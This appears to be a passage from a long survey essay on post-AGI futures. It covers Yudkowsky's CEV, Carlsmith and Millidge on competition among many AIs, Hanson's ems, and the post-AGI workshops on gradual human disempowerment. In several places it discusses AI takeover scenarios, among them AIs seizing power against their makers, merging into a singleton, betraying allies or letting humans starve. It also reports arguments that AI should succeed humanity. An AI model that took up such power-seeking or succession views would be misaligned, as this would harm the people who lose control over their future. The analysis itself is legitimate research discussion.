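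According to Arbital, the AI should leave a matter alone where people's wishes about it still conflict. If nearly everyone would want to survive but they disagree about pizza toppings, it should protect them and let them choose their own pizza. If it found no agreement even about survival, the programmers should suspect that they had defined "volition" badly. That suspicion is reasonable for survival, but people might never agree on how many people should exist, or whether they should live as software. CEV would then keep humanity safe but leave the largest questions about its future unanswered. Yudkowsky might not mind, since he guesses that people want first aid from the AI and would rather decide their future themselves.

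Reflection could also reach different conclusions depending on where it starts. Yudkowsky accepts that reflection under any of several definitions of volition might keep supporting the definition it started from, however long it continued. He would be content with any definition that led to a good place to live, but someone would still have chosen which one to use.

### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to defend including everyone. Suppose some members of al-Qaeda are building a superintelligence and honestly fear ruining the future. He would advise them to look for errors in their own morality and include the rest of the world, rather than trust their own principles. They would advise him to do the same, so he follows that advice himself.

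"Everyone" here means everyone now alive, including infants. Arbital excludes animals and the dead at first, but they could be included later if living people's extrapolated volitions favour it. Part of the reason is political, since the dead, unlike living people, cannot object to the project. A reader replied that others could argue just as well for counting everyone who has ever lived, or for giving more weight to people with more influence. The reader asked why, if the aim is to prevent a fight, researchers, investors and regulators should get so much less influence than they have now. This objection counts against defending equal weights as the obvious way to avoid conflict, but not against defending them as simply fair.

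How the AI combines the wishes matters as much as whose they are. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one method, in which people bargain over the future knowing that, if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person will dictate everything. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For everyone else, the lottery is worth at most

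0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is worse than getting nothing, so the other 99 per cent would hand over all the world's resources to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

The majority might also be selfish and, for example, allow the owners of computers to create conscious software and torture it. Arbital suggests letting the AI's builders check the result through their own extrapolated volitions. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given the power. If the builders reject that too, the AI shuts down. This might protect the software, but it gives the builders a veto that nobody else has.

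### Consent and self-rule

Even if an AI extrapolated people's volition perfectly, there would be a moral objection to acting on it without their consent. A surgeon who operates on a patient without his agreement wrongs him, even if the patient recovers and would have agreed had he been better informed. Yudkowsky accepts a similar principle between humans, that a person who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say, because people predict one another badly and are too eager to interfere for others' own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a well-built AI, which might have neither fault. But that would not remove the objection, because the surgeon would wrong the patient even if he knew perfectly what the patient would eventually think.

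In a dialogue in the essay, Christian Rovner tells Yudkowsky that it doesn't sound right for CEV to coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replies that programmers who wrote their own list of rights into the AI would be imposing their morality on humanity. He also argues that a collective process could give everyone control over their own affairs, whereas a design that began with individual control would fix the programmers' rules for how people interact, possibly forever. This is a good argument about keeping options open, but it gives no guarantee to a minority that loses the first decision. Yudkowsky admits that he might be in such a minority, and says that this would still be better than being dead.

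He also thinks the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies. This makes the problem of consent worse, because if the AI banned Marit from slaughtering animals, she could not challenge its reasons or come to accept them without knowing them.

### Beliefs that favour a controller

A single controller is more attractive to people who believe that moral truth exists and that a sufficiently capable mind could discover it. One excellent reasoner may be enough if ethics resembles mathematics, but if people create values by living together and disagreeing over centuries, a central AI may miss or suppress that process. Yudkowsky doubts that there is one grand moral theory to find, and he designed CEV to work whether or not there is one. Discovering moral truth would not by itself give the AI the right to impose it.

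Beliefs about war matter at least as much. If attack is much easier than defence, a world with many powers may not last. Suppose it runs a 0.1 per cent risk each year of a war that destroys it. Its chance of surviving for a thousand years is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Suppose also that a benevolent controller would prevent all such wars, and that a bad one would be exactly as bad as destruction. The controller is then the better bet if it has more than a 37 per cent chance of being benevolent. If good defences cut the annual risk to 0.01 per cent, the world with many powers has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and the controller would need more than a 90 per cent chance of being benevolent. Someone who fears permanent tyranny more than extinction should require an even higher chance.

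## Carlsmith and Millidge: many AIs in competition

A world of many powers could avoid war for a thousand years and still turn out badly if competition kept rewarding those who gave up leisure and kindness until neither was left.

### Where the worry comes from

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues against the belief that evolution will keep producing things people value because it has done so before. He imagines software minds that save money by replacing parts of themselves with standard modules, much as a firm pays another company to run its payroll. A mind would lose little by outsourcing its arithmetic, but if it outsourced nearly everything, it might out-earn its neighbours and no longer be conscious.

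Hanson's model of the wasteful race to colonise space, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), depends on the same kind of selection. If no ship can travel faster than light, the colonists at the frontier always descend from those who moved on fastest. Even if most colonists would rather stop and plant gardens, those who do will fall behind, and the first to reach each new star will be those who use what they find there to launch more ships.

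Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, collected many such cases in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which takes its name from a god who demands child sacrifice. In one, rats settle an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. They breed until food runs short. Rats that give up art to look for food then leave more offspring, and eventually no rat makes art, though every rat might have preferred an island where they all made art.

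### Carlsmith's talk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay conflates two problems that need different solutions. He separated them in a July 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?* He uses "goodness" to mean things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He assumes these will survive in the very long run only if reasonably powerful agents want them to.

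Carlsmith begins with a parent who hires a guard to protect her children at night. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's care directs it, and the children are what she values. In today's economy one person often fills all three roles, for example a baker who works to feed himself because he cares about his own welfare. AGI could separate these roles. Carlsmith thinks human labour is bound to lose to sufficiently advanced machines. He points out that lasting demand for human priests and poets, which some people expect, depends on humans still having the money to pay for them.

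Human values might still stay competitive if everyone owned an AI that earned money, fought off thieves, and let its owner spend the proceeds as she liked. Carlsmith finds this picture rather alien but grants it for the sake of argument. He also grants that alignment doesn't make an AI less effective, so one that pursues what its owner cares about works as well as one that pursues something easier to measure, such as clicks. He then asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage because of what they are. He thinks this question is the clearest way to understand why some people fear, even if every AI is aligned, gradual disempowerment, which is the loss of human influence through many small handovers to AI.

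Some competition, such as an arms race, leaves all the competitors worse off. They can avoid this by coordinating, for example through a treaty that each can check the others are keeping. Coordination is hard, but Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about it, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to verify and harder to break.

### Stealing a rival's strategy

Coordination doesn't help if one side's values win outright. Whether that can happen depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use and so have no inherent disadvantage. The name comes from the mathematics of games. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, an extra stone never hurts its owner, and no game ends in a draw. The second player can't have a sure way to win, because the first player could place a stone anywhere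 and then use the same method.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI in 2019. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent. If people can copy whatever the AI does to grow, they can hope to end up with about 99 per cent of the future. Carlsmith's example is a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only paperclips. They gather resources in the same ruthless way and differ only in what they finally do with them.

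Carlsmith's counterexample is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning up a whole galaxy let a fleet reach the next one 1 per cent faster, the utilitarian would refuse because she wants to fill the galaxy with happy beings, and the paperclip AI would refuse because it wants the metal. These two could agree not to burn galaxies, but a locust would gain nothing from the agreement, since it likes burning them. Carlsmith claims no expertise in the physics and doesn't know whether burning a galaxy would really make the fleet faster.

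Carlsmith lists less exotic ways that agents with good values could lose. A state that won't lie or break treaties may fall to one that will. The most productive economy might run on suffering, and people who hate suffering could copy it only by causing what they most want to prevent. Anyone who cares about humans has to protect their frail bodies, which an enemy can target. Some values may spread more easily by persuasion than others. Agents who don't mind what their successors want don't have to work to keep them loyal, and agents who never ask whether they are making a mistake act sooner. He is wary of taking comfort from the success of liberal democracies, because they have competed for only a hundred years or so, and against few of the political systems that might be possible.

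A questioner objected that bad agents can have scruples and weak points too. Carlsmith agreed, and admitted that it was a bit of a cheat to search all possible values for ones that beat his own. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in the sea but loses to it on land. The locust example therefore shows that strategy-stealing can fail, but gives little reason to expect locusts. A better reason is his point that agents may gradually become locusts. Someone who starts out wanting money for her children and comes to want it for its own sake will probably end up with more of it, and others may imitate her.

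### The price of stopping locusts

If such agents would win, the obvious remedy is to stop them from arising, or at least from growing strong. Governments might forbid anyone to create them, or limit space colonisation, reproduction, technical progress or the build-up of weapons. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

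It may not even be possible, because the enforcers would have to foresee which values were dangerous and watch for drift toward them in their own ranks, while leaving people room to learn and change. A body that can stop anyone from building a fleet can probably also stop anyone from organising an opposition. Carlsmith warns that people who call for restrictions tend to picture the best version and then get a worse one. The worse version could be tyranny, or just stagnation under something like a medieval guild, which keeps out newcomers who do better work.

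He also thinks people may exaggerate how bleak a world of locusts would be. Locusts would have to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would keep getting more intelligent. If every mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. It might have more variety than a universe of identical paperclips, because the competitors would keep adapting to one another. Carlsmith compares it to nature today, which some people admire and others find horrifying. Still, he thinks a world of unlimited competition is likely enough to be terrible that people shouldn't just let it happen. He tentatively concludes that the best futures require a good deal of restriction, at least on locusts, despite the risks.

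One listener remarked that liberal democracies already place targeted limits on capitalism, and Carlsmith agreed that his view wasn't far from this. Another asked what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained itself met aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith said the restrained civilisation would lose or get dragged into an arms race, though he guessed that life is too rare for anyone else to be within reach.

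### How a small advantage spreads

A simple model shows what Carlsmith fears. Suppose one type of AI starts as 1 per cent of the population and gains 1 per cent on its rivals at each step. The ratio of its numbers to theirs starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each time. It reaches half the population when

1.01ᵗ = 99, or t = ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 462

After another 462 steps, the type makes up 99 per cent. People have centuries to notice and respond if each step takes a year, but the type reaches half in about fifteen months if each step takes a day. The outcome depends heavily on whether rivals can copy its advantage. If they all do so after 100 steps, the type stops growing at 2.7 per cent.

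Now suppose that the advantage shrinks as the type becomes more common. If its share of the population is p, let its advantage be

1% × (1 − 2p)

It gains 1 per cent a step when it is very rare and loses 1 per cent a step when it is nearly universal. It grows when it is below half and shrinks when it is above, so it settles there. It gets there slowly, taking about 640 steps to reach 40 per cent. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. For example, as one colour of snail becomes common, birds get better at spotting it, and the rarer colours do well.

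The type need not settle at half the population, though. If its advantage fell only from plus 1 per cent to minus 0.1 per cent, it would settle at about 91 per cent. If the advantage never fell to zero, the type would take over completely. Even where several types survive, they could all be different kinds of locusts, because the model covers only how many types survive and not whether any of them is worth having.

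### Millidge's reply

At a December 2025 workshop in San Diego on society after AGI, AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition might preserve more than its critics think. He calls a future with one dominant AI "monotheism" and a future with many "polytheism", and he thinks people have hardly explored the second.

Millidge starts with the great many species of plankton, which coexist even though they compete fiercely for light in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, where the single best species might be expected to replace all the others. One reason they coexist is that energy spent on armour can't also go on growth, so no organism is best at everything. Each new species also creates openings for others that can live on it or beside it. And when one species becomes very common, the rest come under stronger selection pressure to evolve ways of countering it. Millidge likens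 this frequency-dependent selection to weaker states banding together against a would-be conqueror.

Plankton presumably have no values, so Millidge turns to people, who also evolved under harsh competition. A group whose members help one another can outcompete loners, and he thinks many human values exist because they hold such groups together. Affection keeps allies close, anger deters cheating, and envy stops any one member from growing too strong for the others to punish. Societies then turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as honour and justice. AIs that had to live with one another might arrive at similar ideas for similar reasons. Millidge is less optimistic about slack, the freedom from competition that lets creatures do as they please. He thinks values under no competitive pressure mostly drift into something strange.

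He says this happens only under certain conditions. The parties need roughly equal power, so that nobody can ignore the rest. They must deal with one another repeatedly, and have memories and reputations, so that cheating harms the cheater later. Their computing power must also be limited, because a mind that could work out exactly when stealing would benefit it would have no use for a general rule such as "do not steal". Millidge adds that both sides must be able to gain from trade and communicate well.

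A small example shows how two of these conditions interact. Two traders each earn 3 a round while both are honest. One who cheats earns 5 that round, but only 1 in each later round, because the other never trusts it again. If w is the chance that any given round leads to another, honesty pays when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), or w ≥ ½

So traders who will probably meet again should be honest. But if one of them is so strong that it can still take 3 a round after cheating, it gains by cheating however often they meet.

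Millidge doubts that AIs will meet his conditions. Some may be far more powerful than others, although he notes that the strongest AI might still be weaker than all its rivals combined. If AIs could read one another's minds, cheating might become impossible, and AIs would drop much of morality because they no longer needed it. AIs with enough computing power might calculate the best moment for each betrayal. Two AIs that each cared about only one thing, such as paperclips or staplers, would have less to offer each other than two people with many interests do.

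AIs might also merge. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to send a general to conquer new land, and the general might try to take the throne. An AI could avoid this problem by sending a copy of itself. Millidge accepts that minds might therefore keep combining until only a singleton remained. He hopes that a mind that grows by persuading others to join must offer them something. He compares this to liberalism, which let people with different beliefs work together and so helped liberal societies outcompete others.

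### Friends and allies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest objection in the LessWrong discussion of Millidge's talk. He distinguishes caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from acting like a friend because it is useful. Humans care about their friends for their own sake because evolution built this into them, and they can't easily switch it off. An AI that cooperated only because it was useful would betray its allies as soon as cooperation stopped being useful.

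Millidge suggested that useful habits harden into values when minds can't afford to recalculate everything. Byrnes replies that people drop such habits all the time once they stop being useful. As a child he learned to ask his parents for lifts, and he stopped almost as soon as it no longer served him, which didn't require superintelligence. An AI could also use extra computer chips to run more copies of itself, which would then seek more chips. Byrnes compares this to a horde of zombies making more zombies. Such an AI has little need for friends, because it can make as many allies as it wants.

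He also doubts the hopeful claim that a merged mind must appeal to everyone who joins it. If an AI that wants paperclips merged with one that wants staples and has 1 per cent of the bargaining power, the result could be a mind that cares 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples. Both might prefer that to fighting. On this account, human values would survive a merger only in proportion to the power behind them, whether or not anyone found them appealing.

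Byrnes is right that usefulness alone doesn't produce friendship, but his argument is weaker if AIs can inspect one another's reasoning. If an AI can see that a potential ally would betray it for enough gain, it may refuse to cooperate, which would give an advantage to AIs that really care about their allies. We don't know whether anyone will be able to read AI minds that well. Evolution did somehow turn useful cooperation into real affection in humans, so such a change is possible. Millidge conceded in the thread that competition doesn't always produce goodness, claiming only that it can and that it did in human evolution.

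### War between galaxies

Locusts would matter much less if a peaceful civilisation could defend what it has. Carlsmith said in his talk that people keep assuring him that defence will beat attack in space, and that their confidence astonishes him. Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, commented on the talk that he thinks there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence wins. He therefore estimates that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

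Millidge analyzes a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light years apart. A 10³⁵-watt beam, which would use much less power than a galaxy's stars put out, could blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. The target would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than light. But the attackers' aim would rely on information that was five million years old by the time the beam arrived. They could hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but would mostly miss habitats that changed course at random.

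Projectiles could steer towards moving targets. But at 90 per cent of the speed of light, they would give a defender who spotted the launch more than 250,000 years to prepare, and the defender would only have to nudge them off course. Invasion ships would have to brake, which would make them visible for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that an attacker would need far more resources than a defender who had scattered its population and stayed alert.

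Rob Wiblin, who presented this analysis on the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it might affect decisions that humanity faces fairly soon. If nobody can dislodge a civilisation from a galaxy it has settled, whoever arrives first keeps it, which gives everyone a reason to hurry. Greenblatt says strategy-stealing could also fail if there were a race to launch probes, because people who wanted time to reflect would set out late. He also mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If somebody with few resources could trigger it, ordinary defences wouldn't help, and someone would have to police everyone.

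Millidge thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched within a single galaxy, where information is far more current. AIs will first compete on one planet, so the difficulty of attacking another galaxy is no reason to expect that early competition to be safe.

### Recognisable values without people

Suppose things go as Millidge hopes, and in a few thousand years AIs trade fairly, keep their promises, play games and punish cheats, but no humans are left. One commenter on his talk compared such a society to a world of corporations. Companies have reputations and make agreements, which the commenter finds useful, but he or she doesn't care about any company for its own sake and thinks a world of only companies would be dead. The comparison fits if the AIs feel nothing. If they enjoy the games and mind when a friend betrays them, their world is more like a foreign country, and someone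 could reasonably call it good even if they had no relatives there.

It would still matter how the humans disappeared. If the last of them died old and content after generations of small families, the world would have lost something precious, but perhaps nobody would have done wrong. If the AIs took the humans' farmland and let them starve, the AIs' fairness would have extended only to those strong enough to be worth cooperating with. Another commenter thought humans have behaved this way, treating people of similar power kindly enough and other animals badly. Millidge agreed that cooperation among AIs need not include humans. This is a serious gap in his case, because rough equality of power is one of his own conditions. If Carlsmith is right about human labour, people could meet that condition only through AIs that acted on their behalf.

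### Ems and mind children

Hanson has described a competitive future in more detail than almost anyone. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the first machines to match people are "ems", software copies of particular human brains. Employers can copy a good em at will, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running one. For the same reason, most ems are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. An em with a tedious job may make a copy of itself that works for a few hours and then ends. Humans who own shares or land live comfortably on the returns, but those who enter the em era without assets depend on charity.

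Ems work for most of their waking lives, but they also joke, fall in love and worry about their standing, because they are copies of people who did. Hanson thinks most of them would find their lives worth living, and notes that our own ancestors would find much about us disturbing. Human values survive extreme competition in his scenario, but only while copying a brain is the cheapest way to get a good worker. He assumes engineers will be able to run copied brains long before they understand them well enough to redesign them. Once somebody learns to remove the parts of a brain that daydream, Bostrom's modular minds become possible again.

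Some people would welcome successors that were much less human than ems. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), regarded future machines as humanity's offspring, born of human minds instead of bodies, and expected them to outgrow their parents. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error methods that train many AI systems, argued in a 2023 talk that people should plan for AI to succeed them, not resist it. Hanson adds that no generation has controlled what its distant descendants would value. He thinks people who fear AIs are treating them as outsiders and claiming too much control over the future. In an essay on this charge, Carlsmith finds parts of it implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. His own remedy for locusts would have people now alive forbid whole classes of successor, which is the kind of control Hanson objects to.

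The comparison with children is weakest in the case that matters most, when an AI seizes power against its makers' wishes. Parents usually raise a child for years, pass on many of their values, and don't expect the child to kill them. Greenblatt argues that, other things being equal, humans are more likely to share one's moral views than an AI that seized power this way. He was replying to a preference utilitarian, someone who thinks a future is good to the extent that its inhabitants get what they want, whoever they are. Such a person may not mind who takes over, since AIs have preferences too. Greenblatt answers that a world whose rulers tried to satisfy as many preferences as possible might do far better by that standard than one whose rulers pursued only their own.

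Greenblatt does care about AIs. He calls present AI development unacceptably irresponsible, partly because nobody can confidently tell whether an AI is suffering or consents to its situation. But he also wants humans to have a say. He asked an opponent, who favours speeding AI up despite the risk of a violent takeover, to imagine that 100 randomly chosen English speakers spent several months with the relevant experts and then decided how much of that risk to accept in exchange for faster progress. Greenblatt asked whether the opponent would change his mind if the group came out strongly against him, and suspected that the opponent would not.

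## The post-AGI workshops: protecting people whose work is no longer needed

Greenblatt's 100 English speakers could affect the future only if someone with power felt obliged to listen to them. Governments and companies listen to ordinary people partly because they depend on their taxes, military service, labor and purchases. In 2025 a group of researchers began holding workshops on what might protect people once that dependence ends.

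### Three workshops

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, organised the first workshop in July 2025 with Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit. According to its announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the workshop would examine what roles humans could play after AGI and "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". Carlsmith gave his talk on whether good values can compete as a keynote.

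Duvenaud said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. He had hoped the event would make the lack of a plan obvious, but feared it would suggest that experts had the problem under control. The best plan he knew of was still to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold.

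Millidge spoke at the second workshop, held in San Diego that December. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* also listed the economist Anton Korinek on the economics of AI. One of the organisers wrote afterwards that nobody yet had good answers to the question of how the world could be nice for humans, but that people were beginning to agree on useful ways to approach it. Another participant had heard little specific discussion of economics or politics after AGI, mostly because it is nobody's job to think about them.

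The third workshop took place in Berkeley in May 2026. The announced speakers included Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and Anton Leicht on "The Permanent Periphery". According to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, participants would ask how political systems could adapt once they no longer need humans, and whether any equilibrium preserves human values that don't help anyone compete. No public account of their conclusions seems to have appeared, so there is no sign yet that anyone has answered Duvenaud's complaint.

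### Why institutions have served people

The first workshop's organisers had already explained their worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper written with several colleagues. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a company, but also just by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

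A woman in Toronto can buy coffee every morning because farmers, sailors and baristas want her money, which she has because somebody pays for her work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does her job better and more cheaply, she loses her wage, and coffee sellers no longer have a reason to cater to her tastes.

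Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Young people will also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers will find fewer skilled people and turn to AI sooner. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford food and housing.

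States have needed people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. A government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks a mutiny, and one that lets its schools decay will collect less tax in twenty years. AI could supply the revenue, the clerks and the soldiers. The nearest existing case is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. Qatar gives its citizens free health care and charges them no income tax, but they don't choose their ruler. Norway is also rich in oil, but it was a democracy long before it found the oil and remains one. These cases suggest that a state can treat people generously without needing them, and that citizens keep political power more easily if they already have strong institutions when the money arrives.

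The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. AIs that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep an idea in circulation even if it harmed every human who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and later models learned from those texts. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in another company's model. The example shows that a machine personality can spread, but Sydney did little damage and people did most of the sharing, so it doesn't show that culture could escape human influence.

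### How one loss leads to another

A healthy institution can correct a failing one, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but the failing institution can also influence the healthy one. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. AI companies with far larger profits could do the same, and weaker rules would increase their profits further.

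A remedy for job loss can also leave people vulnerable in a new way. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their labor or taxes. If it later halves the payments to a region that keeps voting for the opposition, people there can't threaten to strike or withhold taxes. They would have to rely on courts and elections, which the state would have less reason to keep working.

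Duvenaud told Wiblin in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI faithfully did what its operator wanted. Critics on LessWrong doubt this because they expect that people with wise, well-aligned AIs would ask them for advice and learn of the danger in time. One reply gives the hypothetical example of such an AI politely confirming that the country is on a path to disempowerment and needs massive reform of its government, then explaining that it can't help anyone destabilise the government. The critics are right that good advice would help, especially while people still have some bargaining power. But people may see a danger coming and still be unable to prevent it, just as miners may know for years that their pit will close and be unable to keep it open.

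*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because factories might lose their customers when wages disappear, and angry voters might shut down data centres. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI-run firms could increasingly sell to one another. That trade might keep the economy growing, but this answer doesn't explain how the firms would overcome voters' opposition while votes still counted.

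Others question whether the loss would be so bad. A commenter on the paper suggested that people should come to regard sophisticated AIs as people too, and that gradually sharing the future with them might then be acceptable. Duvenaud asked whether this was "just complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over". His reply is a little unfair, since sharing power is different from surrendering it. But anyone who suggests sharing the future with AIs needs to say which AIs would deserve a share and what would stop them from taking the rest.

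### Would competition force states to cut welfare?

At the July 2025 workshop, Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, argued that even rulers who want to look after their citizens may be unable to do so. He was presenting work with Allan Dafoe. Schaeffer (2025) summarized the argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies, so competition selects among institutions over time. A new technology that looks harmless can therefore make lives worse if it gives an advantage to institutions that neglect people. Schaeffer, who was in the audience, couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong.

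Suppose a state produces 100 units a year and spends 20 of them on schools and hospitals. Without those services, its workers would be sicker and less skilled, and output would fall by 30. Cutting them would free 20 units for the army but leave the state 10 units weaker overall. If AI did all the work, the same cut would free 20 units without reducing output. Hospitals would then be a military burden instead of an asset, even if the technology had also cured diseases and ended drudgery.

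The conclusion depends on competition being harsh enough for those 20 units to determine whether a state survives. Some evidence suggests that rivalry changes what states do. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two hundred years, finds that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among more states, because their leaders fear attack or coercion. But Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues that states can survive with many different policies. If so, a country could spend a fifth of its output on its citizens' happiness for centuries without being conquered.

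Military pressure doesn't always reduce welfare, either. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016) finds that after 1945, democracies with strong allies responded to this pressure by cutting taxes at first and shifting public money towards social spending, while autocracies with strong allies raised taxes. This evidence applies less well to a future with AGI, because those democracies still needed their citizens to work, fight and vote.

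Liam Patell, of the AI governance institute GovAI, spoke after MacInnes and disagreed with him. He used evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread, to argue that competition can leave welfare intact under certain conditions. He gave the example of a world with only two competing states, which has an equilibrium that maintains welfare.

Two states might manage this if each would rather keep its hospitals and can see the other's budget. If one closes its hospitals to buy drones, the other does the same before the drones are ready. Both lose their hospitals and neither gains a military advantage, so neither has a reason to start. With ten states this is harder, because each may wait for someone else to respond, or may cut welfare out of fear of a third country. Even two states would fail if one could hide its spending or win a war before the other reacted.

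The arrangement also requires rulers who want to provide welfare. Patell's argument is a good answer to the claim that competition must destroy welfare, but it doesn't address what happens to citizens whose government has stopped caring about them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this could happen even in a world at peace.

### A household that grows richer and matters less

If people can't rely on wages or governments, they might live off what they own. Suppose a household has €1 million and earns a return of 10 per cent a year after inflation, exactly what AI-run firms earn. It spends 4 per cent of its wealth at the end of each year, while the firms reinvest everything. After 50 years their wealth has multiplied by

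household: (1.10 × 0.96)⁵⁰ = 1.056⁵⁰ ≈ 15

firms: 1.10⁵⁰ ≈ 117

The household now has about €15 million and spends more than €600,000 a year, but the ratio of its wealth to the firms' has fallen to about 13 per cent of its starting value (0.96⁵⁰). After a century, the household is more than 230 times richer than at the start, and that ratio is below 2 per cent of its starting value.

The family may still live comfortably, because it can buy more of anything that AI makes cheaper or more plentiful, such as medicines or clothes. It will struggle only to buy things whose supply can't grow, such as land. If land prices rise as fast as the firms' wealth, a family that could once afford a garden of 1,000 square metres can afford only 130 square metres. Korinek made a related point at the San Diego workshop when he said that people should discuss relative prices instead of just saying costs will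 fall.

Political power depends more on relative wealth. If households and firms start out spending equal amounts on lobbying, and each group keeps spending the same share of its wealth, firms will outspend households nearly eight to one after 50 years. Equal votes would protect households as long as elections decided important matters, but firms could use their money to influence what elections decide, including property laws. A family with no influence could lose a valuable field if someone powerful wanted it. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Duvenaud discussed how property rights could erode without a sudden takeover.

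The household could protect its position by spending less. If it spent 1 per cent of its wealth a year, it would keep about 60 per cent of its relative wealth after 50 years, but it would have to live on €11,000 in the first year. The calculation also assumes that the household owns no shares in the firms. If its savings were invested in them, it would fall behind mainly those owners who spend almost nothing, such as a few billionaires, or AIs that in effect own themselves. Spreading ownership widely would therefore do a lot to keep wealth in human hands, though people who sold shares to live on would still become poorer relative to those who didn't need to.

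Someone who starts with nothing still has nothing after 50 years, whatever the rate of return. The usual proposal for such people is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A speaker in San Diego stressed that a global one would be enormously expensive. Paying 8 billion people $10,000 a year would cost $80 trillion, roughly 70 per cent of what the world now produces. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the share would fall to about 7 per cent. A critic thought that even 1 per cent of the AI companies would pay for a much better life for everyone on Earth. The organiser who had reported the speaker's point agreed that the cost might be small by then, but saw a danger in the transition. Governments would have to either set up the scheme beforehand and make it survive the upheaval, or set it up afterwards, when the people who need it would have little leverage.

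### The right to leave

The 2026 survey of positive visions on the Effective Altruism Forum uses the term "liberal pluralist futures" for several proposals to keep people free without deciding how they should live. Different communities would pursue their own ideas of a good life, and no person, state or AI could impose its values on the others, however wise it was. Everyone would have exit rights, meaning they could leave a community they disliked. For example, a woman who grew up in a strict religious settlement could move to a city that let her study physics, and her parents could stay.

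Someone has to guarantee that a person who wants to leave her settlement can go. The settlement may be far more powerful than she is, so a court or a larger authority must be able to overrule it, and nobody can leave that authority's jurisdiction. According to the survey, this problem is probably not fatal, since liberal states already work this way. But after AGI the authority would have to restrain parties much more powerful than any that courts deal with now. It might also have to regulate what kinds of minds people create, because an owner could design conscious software that never wanted to leave, however badly its life was going.

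The loss of work weakens exit in another way. East Germany built a wall in 1961 largely to stop losing doctors and engineers it needed. Governments that need people have a reason to treat them well enough that they stay. A government whose citizens only cost it money might be glad to see them leave, and its neighbours would have no economic reason to let them in. Exit would still help someone escape an abusive community if another place would take her, but the threat of leaving would no longer pressure rulers to treat people well.

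### Paretotopia and cheap bargaining

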